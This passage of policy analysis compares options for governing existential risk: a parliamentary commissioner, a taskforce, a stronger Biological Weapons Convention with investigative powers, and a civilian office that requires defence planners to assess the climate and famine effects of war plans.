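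The New Zealand commissioner would be best placed to criticise ministers, because a parliamentary officer does not work for them. A taskforce could share information more easily, but its members would still belong to the agencies they were judging. Any of these bodies could hold citizens' assemblies and report which groups and countries face the most danger. Britain's experience suggests ministers will accept a coordinator more readily than an independent critic.

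International bodies are the natural answer to free-riding because members can divide the cost and check that others are contributing. They can also apply the same rules to rivals, which a national office cannot do. At present they are very weak. According to the Lowy Institute, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Shulman and Thornley repeat Ord's suggestion of $80 million a year and would give the Convention's staff the power to investigate suspected breaches. The money is only a quarter of one per cent of their whole programme, but the power to investigate is much harder to obtain because states would have to open secret facilities to foreigners. An international body would also not automatically protect the people most exposed to a danger, since powerful members could block it or use it for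 their own purposes.

A civilian office is the most defensible choice to lead a national government's work on existential risk, if it can make defence institutions answer questions about the risks they create. This would take more than the consultation that the American law of 2022 requires. A stronger office could demand an estimate of how a war plan would affect the climate and world food supplies, and require the defence secretary to respond to its findings by a deadline. Its cleared staff could examine the secret parts, and it could publish the rest. The armed forces would keep command of their weapons but would have to include famine when they assess the weapons' effects.
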